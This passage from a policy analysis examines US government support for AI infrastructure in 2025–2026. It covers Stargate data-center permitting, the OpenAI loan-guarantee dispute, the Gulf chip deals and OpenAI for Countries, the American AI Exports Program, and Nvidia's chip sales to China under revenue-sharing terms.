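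Musk left his government post in May 2025. His specific claim may have been right, since a company can announce an investment long before raising the cash. But later construction and borrowing have undercut his broader suggestion that the money would not appear.

### What the government could supply

Trump's main follow-up was an executive order he signed on 23 July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power lines, turbines, chips and other equipment they depend on. A project can qualify in several ways, for example if its sponsor commits at least $500 million. The order, tariffs and tax law together gave the government five main ways to help.

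- Federal agencies must normally study the environmental effects of major actions before they approve them. Trump told agencies to find or create "categorical exclusions", which exempt whole classes of work from detailed study, and to speed up reviews under the clean air, clean water and endangered species laws. States and local governments issue many of the other permits, and the order does not bind them.
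- Trump directed the Interior and Energy Departments to offer sites on federal land, and the military to lease out land on its bases. He also revoked the Biden order that he had said in January he would keep. He kept its central idea of using federal land, but Biden had paired the data centers with clean power.
- A campus that generates its own power can avoid waiting years for a grid connection. Trump's July order favors gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants, and any others that can run on demand. It does not list wind or solar power.
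- American data centers use a great deal of imported equipment, so tariffs raise their costs. A 10% tariff on $10 billion of servers would cost $1 billion. In April 2025, Trump exempted computers and chips from his new country-by-country tariffs.
- Congress writes tax law, but the President can press for changes and sign them. In July 2025 he signed a law that lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year. For a profitable company that buys $10 billion of servers, this lowers the first year's tax by up to $2.1 billion, though later deductions shrink. OpenAI had asked for this change in May, as had many other businesses. OpenAI itself was losing money, so it stood to gain mainly through profitable partners that buy equipment for it.

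Most of these measures help any large builder, including OpenAI's rivals, so the administration can fairly say that in this respect it supported an industry rather than a single company.

The government also became a partner. On 24 November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program in which the Energy Department will combine its supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models into one research platform. He ordered the department to list at least 20 scientific challenges within 60 days and to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform within 270 days. AI agents are meant to test hypotheses and automate experiments. The Department of Energy (2025) aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

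Companies can contribute computing power, data and models to the Genesis Mission, and the Department of Energy has to set rules on who owns the resulting inventions. OpenAI already had a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory. In *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump compared the effort to the Manhattan Project and promised to use the computing revolution "for the benefit of our Nation". His order mentions foreign scientists only briefly, in an instruction to identify opportunities for international collaboration where appropriate, though new medicines or materials could still help people everywhere. The order provides no funding of its own, so the mission depends on money that Congress appropriates.

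### The "backstop" dispute

A loan guarantee is a government promise to repay lenders if the borrower cannot. Lenders then charge less interest, and taxpayers bear the loss if the project fails. Lowering the interest rate on $100 billion of debt by one percentage point saves the borrower $1 billion a year.

OpenAI had sought federal financial help several times before the issue caused an uproar in November 2025. In March it asked the White House science office for tax credits, loans and other support for companies building AI infrastructure, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, later pointed out in a letter to Altman. In May, OpenAI's head of US and Canada policy, Chan Park (2025), asked the Energy Department for low-interest loans and purchase guarantees, and suggested a single loan facility for AI supercomputers, funded by several agencies. The administration seemed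 open to such ideas. In the July order, Trump told the Commerce Department to start an initiative to support large data-center projects financially, possibly with loans and loan guarantees.

On 27 October, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), asked the science office to work with Congress on extending a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers. The credit would have cost the Treasury $175 billion if it had covered all of Stargate's $500 billion, but probably only part of that spending would have qualified. Lehane also requested grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers of materials and electrical equipment. He restated OpenAI's mission to benefit all of humanity, but asked for enough new power plants to "fuel American AI dominance" and argued that American leadership in AI would "lift all Americans".

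The dispute itself took three days:

- On Wednesday, 5 November, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in a public interview that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" for financing data-center chips. The interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, and she answered, "Exactly." Late that day she withdrew the word, writing that it had "muddied the point", and said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*.
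- On Thursday, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. The country had at least five major frontier model companies, he wrote, and "if one fails, others will take its place" (quoted in ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers*). Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centers and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He still wanted governments to build AI infrastructure of their own, as The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* reported.
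- On Friday, unnamed officials said a financial backstop for AI companies was not on the table, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

Altman's denial is hard to reconcile with Park's letter six months earlier, which asked for loans and purchase guarantees for exactly this kind of project. Altman also did not withdraw the tax-credit request. OpenAI can answer that a credit open to every builder is ordinary industrial policy, while a bailout rescues one failing company. That distinction is real, but taxpayers would pay for both. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's mission caused the retreat. Any company facing that much public anger and a refusal from the White House would probably have done the same.

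Warren was not satisfied. She wrote that OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years while earning $20 billion a year, and estimated a gap of up to $300 billion between those commitments and its projected revenue. Her estimate is rough because it omits revenue before 2028, which makes the gap look larger, as well as salaries and other costs, which makes it look smaller. Partners such as Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave had also borrowed almost $100 billion to build OpenAI's data centers. In an earlier letter to the White House, which is in the Senate Banking Committee's records, Warren suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the economy so that the government would have to rescue it.

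Sacks's argument is only a partial answer to this. Another laboratory could replace OpenAI's models, but it might not take over OpenAI's contracts, and the partners would still owe their lenders. On 18 November, Warren asked Sacks for a firm commitment against a bailout, and she said she had received no reply by late January.

In August 2025, the federal government agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for a 9.9% stake. It paid with federal awards that Intel had won under Biden but not yet received, so it needed no new money from Congress. Trump had described a similar bargain for the video app TikTok at the Stargate event, saying that if Washington gave a buyer the permit to operate, "the United States should get half".

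A shareholder gains if the company recovers, while a guarantor takes on losses and usually earns at most a fee. Intel is also harder to replace than OpenAI, because it is the only American company that both develops and manufactures the most advanced processors in the United States. These are reasonable grounds for treating Intel and OpenAI differently. But the government also regulates Intel's competitors, and its stake in Intel weakens any claim that the administration leaves success and failure to the market.

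### What the companies built and who paid

By October 2025, OpenAI counted more than $400 billion in planned investment over three years and nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) used satellite images and company documents to assess all seven American sites in April 2026 and found that only Abilene was operating, at an estimated 0.6 gigawatts.

| Site | Planned capacity (gigawatts) | Main power source |
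|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | On-site gas and the grid |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | On-site, type unknown |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Grid |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Grid |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Grid |

Epoch AI concluded that the companies had enough time to finish by 2029, but warned that problems with financing, equipment or politics could prevent this. OpenAI had already dropped a plan to expand the Abilene campus to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft took the adjacent site. *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the original campus was nearly complete in November 2026.

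In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The campus would have more capacity than the seven earlier sites combined.

Private companies have taken on much of the risk Friar wanted the government to share. Oracle raised about $10 billion in stock and $10 billion in debt in November 2026, and said that this money and financing from its suppliers fully covered its contract with OpenAI. In July, Nvidia was considering whether to back a $250 billion loan for a new OpenAI campus, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026). Nvidia has a commercial reason to back the loan because it sells the chips the campus needs. Supporters of the White House's refusal see these deals as evidence that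 the industry could pay for itself. The deals also tie more large companies to OpenAI's success, which is the danger Warren described.

### Electricity bills and local opposition

People living near the new data centers gained bargaining power that neither Trump nor Altman had mentioned in January 2025. Utilities usually spread the cost of new power plants and lines across their customers. If a utility spends $2 billion to connect a data center campus and recovers the money from a million households over 20 years, each household pays $100 a year, before interest, for equipment it did not need. The households may still have to pay if the campus closes early.

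By early 2026, some communities were rejecting projects. Lordstown banned future data centers, and residents opposed the Michigan site. Trump acknowledged that the industry needed "some PR help". On 4 March 2026, he brought executives from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and xAI to the White House for the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. In Senate Democrats' transcript *President Trump Delivers Remarks at an Energy Ratepayer Protection Roundtable* (2026), he listed five commitments:

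- The companies will supply or pay for all the electricity generation that their AI projects need.
- They will pay for the necessary upgrades to power lines and other delivery equipment.
- They will negotiate separate rates with utilities and pay for the new capacity even if they don't use it.
- They will invest in local communities and train workers.
- They will provide backup power to local grids in times of need.

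The third commitment addresses campuses that close early. In return, Trump promised approval for companies' own power plants within two to four weeks. He predicted that household bills would fall because the companies would sell surplus power cheaply. This is uncertain, since campuses that burn gas compete for fuel with homes and other power stations, and the pledge does not cover that effect. Trump described no penalty for companies that break the pledge.

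When Stargate launched, Trump promised to make it easier for the companies to build data centers. He later also asked them to protect voters from the cost. He promoted the pledge again in July 2026.

OpenAI went further on 5 November 2026, two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress. It promised to pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure at future American campuses that it "owns and operates", and proposed industry rules to protect residents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). But other companies own much of what OpenAI uses. Oracle or SoftBank was to own the hardware at all seven original sites, and OpenAI is leasing the 10-gigawatt campus. Those sites might be covered only by the March pledge.

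OpenAI was also considering calling data centers "compute campuses" (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'*). It planned to continue its data-center expansion despite the midterm election result (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep*).

### Gains and costs abroad

Americans could reject data centers near them, and they won promises from the companies and the President by doing so. Stargate also affects people in other countries, but they had no comparable influence over it.

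The best argument that people in other countries benefit is that they can use the models. In October 2025, Lehane told the White House that OpenAI had more than 800 million weekly users, most of whom paid nothing. A student in Kenya can use a model running in Texas, so new American capacity can serve people abroad. Foreign investors such as SoftBank and MGX may also earn a return. But American officials can restrict access to the models, and OpenAI has not promised other countries a share of the income from its American data centers.

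The data centers' carbon emissions also affect other countries. At about 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, a typical figure for gas power, the Shackelford and Doña Ana campuses would together emit about 15 million tonnes a year if they ran constantly at full capacity. That is around 0.04% of world emissions, which is a large amount for two sites. AI might eventually help reduce emissions elsewhere, but neither OpenAI nor the administration made its support for Stargate conditional on that.

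In May 2025, OpenAI began offering to help other countries build their own data centers, and a campus called Stargate UAE became the first project. Park told the Energy Department that, in exchange, these countries would invest in Stargate in the United States.

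## Sales of American AI abroad: the Gulf deals and OpenAI for Countries

On 7 May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, an offer to build data centers with other governments. Altman testified the next day at a Senate hearing titled "Winning the AI race" (Axios, *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*, 2025), and Trump flew to the Gulf the following week. From then on, OpenAI and the administration presented sales of American AI as a way to keep the United States ahead and as help for the countries that bought it.

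### What OpenAI offered other governments

OpenAI (2025) said that many governments had asked for "their own Stargates". It offered each partner four things:

- help with building data centers in the country, so that its data could stay there
- a version of ChatGPT for its citizens, adapted to their language and culture, for uses such as health care, education and public services
- security and safety controls that OpenAI would keep improving
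- a national fund for start-ups, with money from OpenAI and local investors

In return, partners would invest in expanding Stargate, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI wanted ten such projects in the first phase. In 2024, Altman had proposed a fund to help other countries pay for computing capacity. Under OpenAI for Countries, the partners help pay for OpenAI's capacity, although some money would go from OpenAI to the partners through the start-up funds.

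OpenAI called its product "democratic AI", meaning AI that protects long-standing democratic principles. Its examples were people's freedom to choose how they use AI, a free market, and preventing governments from using AI "to amass control". In a policy paper the next month, OpenAI (2025) contrasted this with China's "autocratic version of AI".

According to Axios, OpenAI also promised to work with the US government, which controls exports, to decide where its technology could go. In a separate statement on security, OpenAI began with its mission to benefit all of humanity and listed three principles for advancing it abroad: keep its technological lead, build a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI", and keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. OpenAI may sincerely believe that these principles serve its mission, but it also had a commercial reason to write them,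 because it needed export licenses for its foreign projects. The principles also give no guidance for cases where American leadership conflicts with the interests of other people.

### The Gulf agreements of May 2025

Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) from 13 to 16 May. Altman, Musk and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, joined him in Riyadh. Huang announced there that Nvidia would sell 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, an AI company that the Saudi sovereign wealth fund had just launched. The same week, the Commerce Department said it would drop President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped sales of advanced chips to most countries, including the three that Trump visited.

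In Abu Dhabi, Trump and the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, announced an AI data center campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, half of Stargate's target for the United States. At full capacity, it could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current power demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

OpenAI's part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster on that campus that the partners launched on 22 May. Digital Watch's *OpenAI to operate new AI cluster in Abu Dhabi’s Stargate UAE project* reported that the Emirati company G42 would build it and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* shows Altman, Huang and Son at the ceremony beside the country's rulers, including Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser and chairman of G42.

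In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI thanked Trump for making the agreement possible and described "dual investments", with the UAE funding Stargate's American sites as well as the Abu Dhabi cluster. The UAE had also promised Washington that it would fund American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. That promise is more concrete than the huge totals the governments announced. The UAE's pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States is more than twice its annual economic output, and Qatar's $1.2 trillion "economic partnership" is more than five times its own.

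The U.S. approved the chip sales well after the deals were announced. Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department approved the first large sales under the UAE agreement in October 2025, for American companies' data centers, after the UAE had made plans for matching investment. In November the department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Qatar waited another year. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), it can receive up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with 100,000 for its national AI company, QAI, and 200,000 for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate.

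Critics in Congress feared that China would obtain the chips or use them remotely. G42 had used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and agreed to remove it before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. The administration responded to the critics' concerns by setting security conditions. In Qatar, these cover physical access, remote access and customer identity checks, and the Commerce Department monitors compliance.

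Critics also suspected a conflict of interest. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that the Stargate investor MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, had used $2 billion of a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, which the Trump family partly owns, shortly before the chip agreement. The newspaper found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other. The Wall Street Journal later reported that, days before Trump's inauguration, investors backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. The White House denied any conflict. Even if there was no bargain, other buyers of American chips now have reason to think that doing business with the President's family might help them.

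### The American AI Exports Program

On 23 July 2025, Trump extended the approach to the rest of the world with an executive order that created the American AI Exports Program. In the order, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), he wrote that worldwide adoption of American technology would "secure our continued technological dominance" and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. The White House's public summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), described the buyers as "allies and partners worldwide".

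Groups of companies apply to the program with a "full-stack" package, which must cover five layers:

1. Chips, servers, storage, networks and cloud services
2. Systems for supplying and labeling data
3. AI models
4. Security for those models
5. Applications for particular uses, such as farming or medicine

A health ministry without its own engineers might find a complete package useful. The ministry would also have more trouble changing suppliers later, which helps the seller and supports the administration's aim of lasting American leadership.

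The government can back these packages with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance. Trump also told the State Department to analyze foreign regulations that make American products less competitive and to help partner countries adopt "pro-innovation" rules, so buyers can expect American diplomats to take an interest in their AI laws.

The International Trade Administration published the detailed rules in April 2026, in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). At least 51% of the hardware's value should normally be American, and Americans must normally own at least 51% of the company that owns the model. Chinese companies cannot take part. A foreign company can supply the main hardware or the models only in exceptional cases, as a "National Champion Enterprise", and only in a package for its own country. For example, the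 French developer Mistral might provide the model in a package for France but not for Senegal.

Officials judge a package by whether it serves the American national interest. They prefer markets where American support could sway a buyer who is choosing between American and Chinese technology. The rules do not require the buyer's government to be democratic, and plans for training local workers are optional. But a poor country choosing between American and Chinese suppliers could use the rivalry to get a better price from both, and officials would have a reason to help the American side offer one.

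Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce named the first 33 successful groups on 16 November 2026, almost sixteen months after Trump's order. By then the program was called the American SI Exports Program. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reported that American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and that the sellers get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal finance. The sellers are not guaranteed a loan or a license. From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering all five layers.

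Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government might just approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. They want it to use the program as a tool of economic statecraft. Asking whether a deal would happen anyway also helps in judging the promise to benefit all humanity. Gulf monarchies can pay for data centers without American loans, but a poorer country might get no data centers without that financing. If the program mostly finances sales to rich buyers, it will do little to spread access.

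### Who can cut off the supply

OpenAI told governments that local data centers would support their "sovereignty", but it meant sovereignty over data. Under its security policy, nobody can access its models or information systems without its direct approval. It also assesses each new model's risks before deployment and may decide that some models are too dangerous for certain locations. These are sensible protections against theft, but they also mean that a partner could pay for a data center and still not receive the latest model.

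Washington has a second veto because it licenses chip exports. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, restricted exports to foreign data centers that supply large amounts of computing power remotely to Chinese companies. It also began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt in those five countries if they meet reporting requirements. A Brazilian cloud company therefore needs Washington's permission to buy chips that an American competitor in Brazil can import without a license. The department also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

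The host country has some power too. The UAE could seize the buildings on its territory or turn off the electricity, but it would then lose future chips and models, which it could not easily replace. Most countries have much less to bargain with than the UAE, which has plentiful energy and over a trillion dollars in sovereign wealth. Their continued access would depend on decisions in Washington and San Francisco, as it did for Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026.

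### Can an autocracy have "democratic AI"?

The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties and jails critics of the government. OpenAI nevertheless described OpenAI for Countries as "rooted in democratic values" when it announced the UAE as the first partner. Under OpenAI's definition, democratic AI prevents governments from using AI to amass control. The UAE's national security adviser chairs the company building the data center in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI expects the state to use its tools in government.

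OpenAI set an even clearer standard in its principles for national security partnerships, which say that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, not "regimes unaccountable to their populations". The UAE's government is such a regime. OpenAI could reply that the passage concerns who should set the rules for state power, and that selling a useful product to a monarchy does not endorse its political system. That is a reasonable defense of the sale, but it does not justify describing the deal as democratic AI.

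OpenAI's best defense is that its rules apply in every country. OpenAI said in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that it would not allow its models to enable persecution or mass surveillance anywhere, including under OpenAI for Countries. A local version of ChatGPT may change the language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a law forces OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user what type of information is missing and why.

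If OpenAI keeps these promises, an Emirati student would get more honest answers about politics from ChatGPT than from a censored local product, and would at least know when an answer had been censored. But the promises allow legally required censorship, and OpenAI is the main judge of whether it keeps them. The ban on surveillance is harder to check, because outsiders cannot see how a security agency uses a model. Published, independent audits of government use would be much better evidence than a general rule.

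If OpenAI refused, the Gulf states could buy Chinese models, which come with no such promises, or use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without supervision. This is a strong argument for selling ordinary access to ChatGPT, but a weaker one for supplying a gigawatt of the best American chips, since China could not have supplied an equivalent in 2025. OpenAI therefore had more bargaining power over the chips than the argument implies, and it did not announce any political condition for using them.

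### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Anthropic faced a similar choice over investment. In 2024 it ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds. In July 2025, WIRED published a message in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, although this would probably enrich "dictators". He was "not thrilled about it", but wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it.

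Amodei distinguished between taking money and handing over control. He still opposed large training clusters in the Middle East, because authoritarian governments could use them to gain military power or leverage over democracies. He argued that an investor with a small stake and no special rights would get only a financial return. But he admitted that investors gain soft power when a company hopes they will invest again. He proposed taking what Anthropic could get without concessions and refusing if investors asked for more.

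The memo is better evidence of Amodei's reasoning than a press release, because he wrote it for employees. It suggests that the mission had some influence, since Anthropic had turned down money that an ordinary start-up would have taken, and Amodei still saw a limit. It also shows that Anthropic gave up its earlier refusal as it became harder to maintain. His justification resembles the line in OpenAI's Charter about needing to be at the cutting edge, and a company can use either to defend almost any source of funds. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's next funding round, in September 2025, and MGX helped lead another in February 2026.

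Both companies may also benefit from the government's export drive. In November 2026 the administration planned to name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including OpenAI and Anthropic, and help them sell abroad, according to *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026). These are American sellers, unlike the foreign "National Champion Enterprises" in the exports program. Five months earlier, Amodei had criticized the policy of spreading the American technology stack around the world. Anthropic would benefit from that policy if it accepted the help, though accepting would not prove that he had changed his mind.

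### The projects in late 2026

OpenAI had said that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would go live in 2026. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that builders had finished the two buildings for this first phase of the campus by early December. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, they were only starting to test and commission the equipment, so the cluster might narrowly miss its date. This phase is 4% of the capacity Trump announced for the campus.

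The American war against Iran did not stop work on the Abu Dhabi campus, but it may have changed the design. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported in September that companies backed by the Emirati state kept building after taking steps to protect workers at the height of the fighting. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes Reuters reporting that, after Iran named the campus as a target, the UAE decided to replace it with a network of smaller, hardened sites. Yet G42 was still planning a 5-gigawatt campus in October, and in December its data-center company was preparing the next phase there. The UAE may keep the first buildings and put later capacity elsewhere. In either case, people in Abu Dhabi now live near a possible military target, and they had no vote on building it.

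In Saudi Arabia, Humain said its plan for more than 6 gigawatts was on schedule and sought an initial $2.5 billion from investors. OpenAI announced data-center projects in Norway, Britain and Argentina during 2025, and by February 2026 it was testing a student version of ChatGPT in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. Estonia is a democracy, and the pilot fits OpenAI's description of the program much better than the Abu Dhabi cluster does.

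OpenAI's largest claim about benefits abroad is that Stargate UAE could serve people within 2,000 miles, "reaching up to half the world's population". One gigawatt shared among 4 billion people is a quarter of a watt each. It could still handle a great many requests, since they would not all use it at once, but price and American permission limit access more than distance does. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as a possible export business for the UAE. Under that plan, the UAE would share in the income from AI by selling services to its poorer neighbors.

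## Nvidia and the export of AI chips to China

The administration wants the world to use American AI and the United States to stay ahead of China. These aims conflict when the buyer is Chinese, because each sale of advanced chips earns revenue for an American company but also gives computing power to the United States' main rival. Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, wanted to sell advanced chips to China. Its co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, grew close to Trump during the President's second term.

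Nvidia mainly supplies the frontier AI companies and, unlike them, does not have a mission to benefit all humanity. This makes it a useful comparison for Anthropic, which campaigned against the sale of AI chips to China.

### What the chips can do

The Commerce Department rates chips by "total processing performance", which is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, often matters more for running a model than for training one.

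| Chip | Total processing performance (approximate) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, designed for China | 2,400 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300, from its Blackwell generation | 60,000 | 8.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,000 | 3.2 |

The H20 calculates much more slowly than Huawei's chip but reads its memory faster, which makes it good at answering users' requests. The H200 is faster than the Huawei chip at both. It has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance and about a quarter of the B300's. David Feith, a former technology director at the National Security Council, told senators that Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR still lagged behind Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best (Feith, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing,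 and Urban Affairs*).

China also makes far fewer AI chips than the United States. Feith cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that American production in 2026 would equal about 6.9 million B300s and Huawei's would equal 62,000 to 160,000. On those figures, even modest exports would matter. By processing performance, 100,000 H200s equal about 26,000 B300s, or 16% to 42% of Huawei's estimated output for the year.

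### The H20 and the 15% share

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within limits that the Biden administration set in 2023. Huang wanted to keep selling it, and in early April 2025 he attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. Days later the government told Nvidia that it now needed a license to sell the H20 in China, because the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments.

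Huang lobbied the administration to reverse the restrictions it had placed on the H20 three months earlier on security grounds, and he met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Within a week, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the decision by calling the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip and saying that Chinese developers should get "addicted" to American technology. He also tied the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers buy from China.

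In August Trump asked for a share of the money. By his own account, he wanted 20% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China, and Huang talked him down to 15%. AMD, an American competitor, accepted the same terms for a similar chip. Lawyers saw several problems with the arrangement:

- The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, and a compulsory payment on each exported chip looks like one. The government could answer that Nvidia agreed to pay, or that chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China never left an American state.
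- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a license application.
- Congress had not authorized the payment or decided how to spend the money.

Nvidia and AMD were in the best position to sue, but they wanted the licenses. The arrangement was also hard to defend as security policy. If selling the H20 to China was dangerous, a payment to the Treasury did not make it safer. Trump answered that the chip was obsolete.

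Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying H20 chips. Regulators summoned Nvidia to explain possible "back doors", or hidden ways to control a chip remotely. Nvidia said there were none. Its H20 sales were only about $50 million in the three months to October 2025, and 15% of that would have been $7.5 million.

### The H200 and the 25% share

Huang next sought permission to sell more powerful chips to China. Trump ruled out Blackwell chips in November 2025. On 3 December Huang met the President and, separately, Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee. He argued that offering China only weakened chips would push buyers away without slowing Beijing's progress, according to The Business Standard's *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota called the discussion healthy, but Senator John Kennedy of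 Louisiana skipped the meeting, Fortune (2025) reported.

Five days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the revenue. Huang had won permission to sell a much better chip than the H20, though not Blackwell. The same day, the Justice Department announced that it had shut down a network that smuggled H100s and H200s to China.

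The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect in January 2026. It had previously refused such license applications by default, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains, but now reviews them case by case. Under BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), exporters must meet several security requirements, show that the sales will not reduce supply for American customers, and have the chips tested by an independent laboratory in the United States. Exports of a chip to China also cannot exceed half of its sales to American customers.

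The testing requirement helped Trump collect his 25%. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the January rule and a tariff proclamation together carry out his bargain. Nvidia's supplier makes the chips in Taiwan, and they must enter the United States for testing before they go to China. The tariff applies when they enter. The Constitution allows taxes on imports but not on exports, and a court could ask whether this is an export tax, since the chips come to the United States only to leave again.

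Feith told senators that China had received no H200s under the new policy as of April 2026. He thought some officials in Beijing might want to force Chinese laboratories to rely on Huawei, while others might be holding out for Blackwells or already getting better chips by other routes.

### Other routes, and the November 2026 rule

One of those routes was smuggling. Feith cited an independent estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. The range is wide because smuggled chips go unreported, but even the low end is far larger than China's legal H200 imports as of April. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send Nvidia servers to China through Malaysia.

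Chinese companies could also rent American chips in foreign data centers, which was usually legal because the chips never entered China. Some appear to have bought Blackwells through subsidiaries abroad. Feith blamed a gap that opened in May 2025, when the administration stopped enforcing Biden's AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that sales to these subsidiaries require a license. A bureau spokesperson told Tolomia (2026) that the requirement had been in place since 2023, which may be legally correct, but the bureau still saw a need to remind exporters of it.

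The larger change came on 16 November 2026, with the rule on remote access and on chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Huang had resigned four days earlier. The rule went against his aim of selling more widely, although it covered data centers outside China, not licensed H200 sales to buyers inside it. An exporter now needs a license if it knows a data center will supply companies based in China with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s or 200 B300s, a small fraction of what a frontier laboratory uses. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that the rule does not apply to systems used by online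 retailers and social media companies.

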